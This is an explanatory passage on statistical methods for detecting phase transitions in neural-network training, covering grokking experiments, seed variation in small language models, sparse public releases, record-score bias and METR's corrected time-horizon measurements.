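Binder's original ratio suits quantities such as magnetisation, which can point either way and have a natural zero. The m used here has no such symmetry, and its zero depends on counting five directions. Adding 2 to every value of a standard Gaussian changes U from 0 to 0.43 without changing the spread. Bi and colleagues therefore call their ratio "Binder-like" and rely on where its curves cross rather than on its absolute value. Counting three directions led to the same conclusions, while counting ten weakened the contrast.

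### What the two grids show

Bi and colleagues began with a broad grid, then trained more networks near the boundary with larger primes.

| | Broad grid | Denser grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Runs for addition | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Crossing point | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
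| Advantage of continued growth (AIC points) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings lie close together and do not drift significantly with size on either grid. Bi and colleagues keep only the main group of crossings and exclude the others in the data. The boundary is at somewhat higher fractions for subtraction and multiplication, so its position depends on the task.

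At a true transition, the largest variance across seeds should keep growing with the prime. To test this, Bi and colleagues fit a power law, which keeps growing, and a curve that levels off, each with two parameters. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which accounts for a fit's error and number of parameters and is lower for better fits. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 points on the broad grid and 16.8 on the denser one.

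When two curves have the same number of parameters, their difference in AIC is n times the logarithm of the ratio of their squared errors, where n is the number of peaks. If each prime supplies one peak, the reported AIC differences imply that the levelling curve's squared error was 2.4 times the power law's on the broad grid and 16 times on the denser one. The result is clear evidence against this particular levelling curve. It is weaker evidence against gradual change in general, because the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and a peak that levels off beyond that range could still look like a power law within it.

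The study doesn't settle whether the transition is continuous or first-order. Two distinct states can exist at the boundary of a first-order transition, such as the boiling of water, but the states become indistinguishable at the boundary of a continuous one. The difference matters for early warning because the old state must weaken in a continuous transition, while both states can still be locally stable at a first-order boundary.

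Results on the broad grid suggested a continuous transition. On the denser grid, U became negative for the two largest primes, a possible sign of two coexisting states. But the distributions of m across seeds had one peak, and as the exponential example shows, a long tail can make U negative. Fifty seeds might also be too few to reveal a small second group, because a state that 4% of runs reach would appear in only two of them on average. Estimates of the transition's exponents were inconsistent, and Bi and colleagues draw no conclusions from them.

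### Boundaries that depend on the length of training

A phase diagram describes settled states, so its boundaries should not move when runs get longer. The runs in Bi and colleagues' study lasted up to 40,000 steps. As in the weight-norm experiment, a run that hasn't grokked by then may need more time. Kataria fitted the time to grok across 297 runs and found that it is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the training fraction. If the same law held here and the boundary only reflected the step limit, doubling the limit would move the boundary from a training fraction of 0.42 to about 0.30. Repeating part of the denser grid with 80,000 steps would test this.

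Kataria describes a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0, below which the network would stay in its memorising state. But a good share of the runs, though fewer than 60%, also grokked at 0.1. Each run had up to 150,000 steps, and the time to grok was inversely proportional to weight decay raised to the power 0.64. By that law, doubling the step limit would let networks grok at about a third of the weight decay.

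Verma puts the boundary for small transformers at 0.0158, about 60 times lower than Kataria's, but the two studies used different networks, learning rates and time limits. Verma also calculates a threshold from the time allowed for training, which is consistent with at least part of the boundary coming from the length of training. A researcher should check that such a boundary doesn't move as training continues before interpreting it as the loss of an equilibrium.

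### Seed variation in language models

The best evidence on how results vary between random seeds at different scales comes from small language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten seeds learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Among the models that learned it, the training step at which they did so varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

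The ability depended on particular attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 attention heads from the first checkpoint with the ability into the checkpoint before it, and this restored most of the missing performance. An attention pattern is therefore a better candidate for the state variable than a benchmark score. But the checkpoints at this stage were 1,000 steps apart, too far to show whether the pattern had an equilibrium that weakened before the jump.

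The same models look much more stable in benchmark averages. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 of these 50 models and found that accuracy developed consistently across seeds. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs with sudden spikes in the loss. These findings are compatible because an average over many questions can stay steady while different seeds learn different things. Agreement between seeds on individual answers fell from about 0.7 around step 1,000 to about 0.5 by step 10,000, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

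Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token. The models first became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, then slowly more alike again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never occurred in smaller ones. If a researcher compares the spread between seeds across sizes at the same step, some of the difference may therefore come from the models being at different stages of training rather than from a threshold.

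Averages can also make a change in the distribution look like a change in every model. In the addition experiments described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that the first successful runs appeared suddenly at a minimum size of three layers or two attention heads, before the most common outcome jumped. On an English grammar task, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while six-layer models split into a large group at 100% and a smaller group at 0%, which had learned a different rule. The larger variance across six-layer models therefore reflects two possible outcomes, not slower recovery around one.

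Ten seeds give only a rough picture of such a split. If all ten succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. A failure mode that affects 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs. Even without a split, the variance estimated from ten seeds has an error of about 45%.

### Public releases

Models that companies release publicly are a poor substitute for a controlled series. There are few of them, the steps between them are large, and there is usually only one run of each. A company may also have picked that run from several, which would hide the variation between seeds.

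A series of releases can easily skip a transition. If compute rises tenfold per release, releases are one unit apart on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A transition spanning a threefold increase in compute covers log₁₀ 3, or 0.48 units. If the transition is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, it has a 48% chance of containing one release and never contains two.

| Growth in compute per release | Chance that a threefold transition contains a release | Chance that a tenfold transition contains a release |
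|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 48% | 100% |
| 30 times | 32% | 68% |
| 100 times | 24% | 50% |

Even one release inside every transition would not help much, because a single point gives no estimate of variance. It could show at most that performance at that scale was between low and high.

Compute is also rarely the only thing that changes. Zhao and colleagues further trained copies of a half-billion-parameter model, and the copies split into two groups when multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data. At 5%, most copies failed to answer in the required format, and above 20% all of them performed around or above chance. Increasing the model's size to 1.5 billion parameters while keeping the share at 10% had a similar effect to raising the share. Someone who compares two releases without knowing their training data can't tell whether a difference comes from the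 model's size or the data.

A new architecture can move the threshold. On one kind of task, Verma estimated the weight decay at which grokking begins as 0.051 for a simple feedforward network, 0.037 for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and 0.014 for Mamba, a newer sequence model. A company that changes architecture between releases may therefore cross a threshold in either direction with the same compute. Post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant or agent, adds another change and can bring out abilities that the original model rarely showed.

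Small changes to the training recipe can also affect comparisons between model sizes. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured when the fall in training loss abruptly slows. In their own series, this happened at around step 5,900 for the smallest models and step 4,600 for the largest, which had 472 million parameters. In two models from another developer, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, it happened at steps 3,700 and 4,600. The slowdown therefore comes earlier in larger models, but the trend seems to reverse at the largest size. Mircea and colleagues attribute the reversal to the learning-rate warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from a low value, which lasted 5,000 steps in OLMo-7B instead of 2,000. Someone who had only the results could have mistaken the reversal for an effect of scale.

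### Record scores

Many charts of AI progress show the best score achieved so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and people often track the record score on it. A record can never fall, so a trend test on a series of records will always show an increase unless no model beats the first.

If every release scored at random around the same average, with no progress, the expected record would still rise, from 1.2 standard deviations above the average after five releases to 1.5 after ten and 1.9 after twenty. The twentieth release would have only a 5% chance of setting a new record, so the series of records would mostly repeat its previous value. It would therefore be highly autocorrelated, even though the scores themselves have no autocorrelation.

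Real progress is much larger than this effect, and the index remains useful for describing that progress. But a researcher looking for fluctuations needs scores for all the models, including those that didn't set a record. Even then, variation between companies' models doesn't show how stable any one model is.

### Changes in measurement

The measuring instrument can change during the series. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as

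1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported and corrected a mistake in this calculation. The fitting program had penalized large values of β, which made the fitted curves too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so the time horizon appeared to grow faster than it did. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut means the old value was 25% too high. If only the latest of several models had an error of that size, a true doubling since the previous model would have looked like a 2.5-fold increase, and the error could have been mistaken for an acceleration.

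The choice of tasks can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon at the time, scored 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public ones. The difference came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

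Uncertainty also grows as models approach the hardest tasks in a test, because there are few tasks they still fail. Estimates then scatter more widely around the trend, which can look like a warning signal even if the models are no less stable. Adding harder tasks reduces the scatter. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the upper limit for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

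The series also has gaps, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some releases may be measured late or not at all. A researcher using such a series should recalculate every point with one version of the test and one method of analysis, and treat any trend that depends on the version as unreliable.

### What a denser in-house series could add

A developer can avoid many of these problems by training a series for the purpose. The models should use the same data, architecture, post-training and tests, and settings such as the learning rate should follow a rule fixed in advance. The developer should also report every run, including failures.

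Training closely spaced models takes a lot of compute near the largest size a developer can train. If ten models span a threefold range of compute, each uses about 12% more than the last. Together they use 6.4 times as much compute as the largest of them, or 64 times as much with ten seeds per size. But if the largest model in the series uses 1% of the compute of the developer's biggest training run, all 100 runs together use less than two thirds of the compute of that run.

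Training many seeds at small sizes could also give advance notice of an ability without any slowing down. If 2% of models at a given size learn the ability, ten seeds have an 18% chance of including a success, and a hundred have an 87% chance. Zhao and colleagues' results on addition suggest that rare successes can appear well before the typical model succeeds. To predict when success will become common, the developer would still have to show that the success rate grows predictably with size.

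Adding a second variable would make finite-size scaling possible. For example, a developer could train models of several sizes with several shares of mathematical text, and check whether an internal measure changes more sharply in larger models and whether the curves for different sizes cross at a common share. Following Bi and colleagues, the developer would be safer varying the size of the task as well, since a larger network may solve the same task differently.

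To look for critical slowing down, the developer would have to measure recovery inside each model and compare the results across sizes. At the end of each run, the developer would hold the learning rate constant, displace a copy of the weights and time its return, as in the test described earlier. Larger models often use lower learning rates, so the developer should measure time in accumulated learning rate and correct for the optimizer's scaling. If recovery slowed steadily towards the size at which an ability appears, for most seeds, that would be direct evidence of a weakening equilibrium with scale as the control parameter.
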